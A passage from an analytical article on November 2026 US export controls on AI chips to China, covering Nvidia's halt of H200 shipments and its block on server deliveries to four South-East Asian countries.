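The US government was clearly the one restricting sales this time, but it is less clear who within it wanted to. The Commerce Department, which normally writes export controls itself, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this rule and that the council had directed its release. The department may have said so publicly to distance itself from the rule, particularly as Trump left that day on a trip to Asia and was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen on the Thursday.

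Congress had also been trying to tighten export controls. The existing controls applied only to physical exports, so renting out a chip in a third country did not count as exporting it to China. The House had passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend the controls to remote access. Senators were considering tougher bills, some of which would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China.

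Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, had also drawn attention to the problem. It is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in breach of American export controls. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

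### Nvidia stops selling the H200

The next day, 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s and other licensed Hopper chips to China. Colette Kress, its finance chief and temporary chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter to 25 October. Its forecast for the next quarter included none, and it had no current plans to ship more. Kress did not say why Nvidia had stopped or whether the halt was permanent, according to a Reuters article republished by the Lebanese news site Ya Libnan.

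The $2.4 billion was Nvidia's first substantial revenue from the H200 licences. At $27,000 per chip, it would have paid for about 89,000 chips. That is consistent with Reuters' report that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, particularly if some of the chips sold were still in Hong Kong. Nvidia had therefore probably not yet booked most of the 600,000 chips stored there as sales.

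Nvidia could afford to give up these sales. The $2.4 billion equaled about 2% of the revenue it had forecast for the quarter, and it had not included any of that money in the forecast. For the Chinese buyers, the 89,000 H200s were equivalent to about a tenth of Huawei's expected output for the year.

Nvidia stopped even though Washington had licensed the sales and Beijing was at last letting some chips in. One possible reason is that Beijing had approved no more purchases, so Nvidia had no approved orders left to ship. The full warehouses in Hong Kong support that explanation. If so, Kress's announcement mostly described what had already happened.

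But other events suggest that the company made the decision itself. Technopolis News reported that, on the day of the announcement, Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and global trade risk. Harvey Jones, newly appointed as its first chair, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A company worried about a smuggling investigation and a hostile Congress might well decide that 2% of its revenue was not worth the trouble.

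Washington may have contributed by increasing the political risk, but there is no sign that it ordered the halt. The new rule covered data centres in other countries, and none of the reports suggests that the government withdrew the H200 licences. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, also reports that the shipments stopped despite American approval. Nvidia most likely chose to give up a business that Beijing had already kept small.

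Huang returned as chief executive later in the month, and within a week Nvidia had told manufacturers to halt deliveries of servers with its chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews, takes this from a Financial Times report with three sources, who said that Dell and Supermicro, which build the servers, had told buyers in those countries that Nvidia would block their orders. Huang had done more than anyone else at Nvidia to win permission for the H200 sales, so his absence could have made the earlier halt easier to agree on. But if that had been the main reason for it, we might expect Nvidia to have become less cautious when he returned.

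Washington had just required additional licences for five countries, including these four, so Nvidia may have halted shipments simply to avoid breaking the new rule. But the rule allowed companies to apply for licences, while Nvidia's instruction stopped shipments to every buyer in the four countries, including those with no Chinese customers. As of 28 November, it was unclear how long the halt would last.
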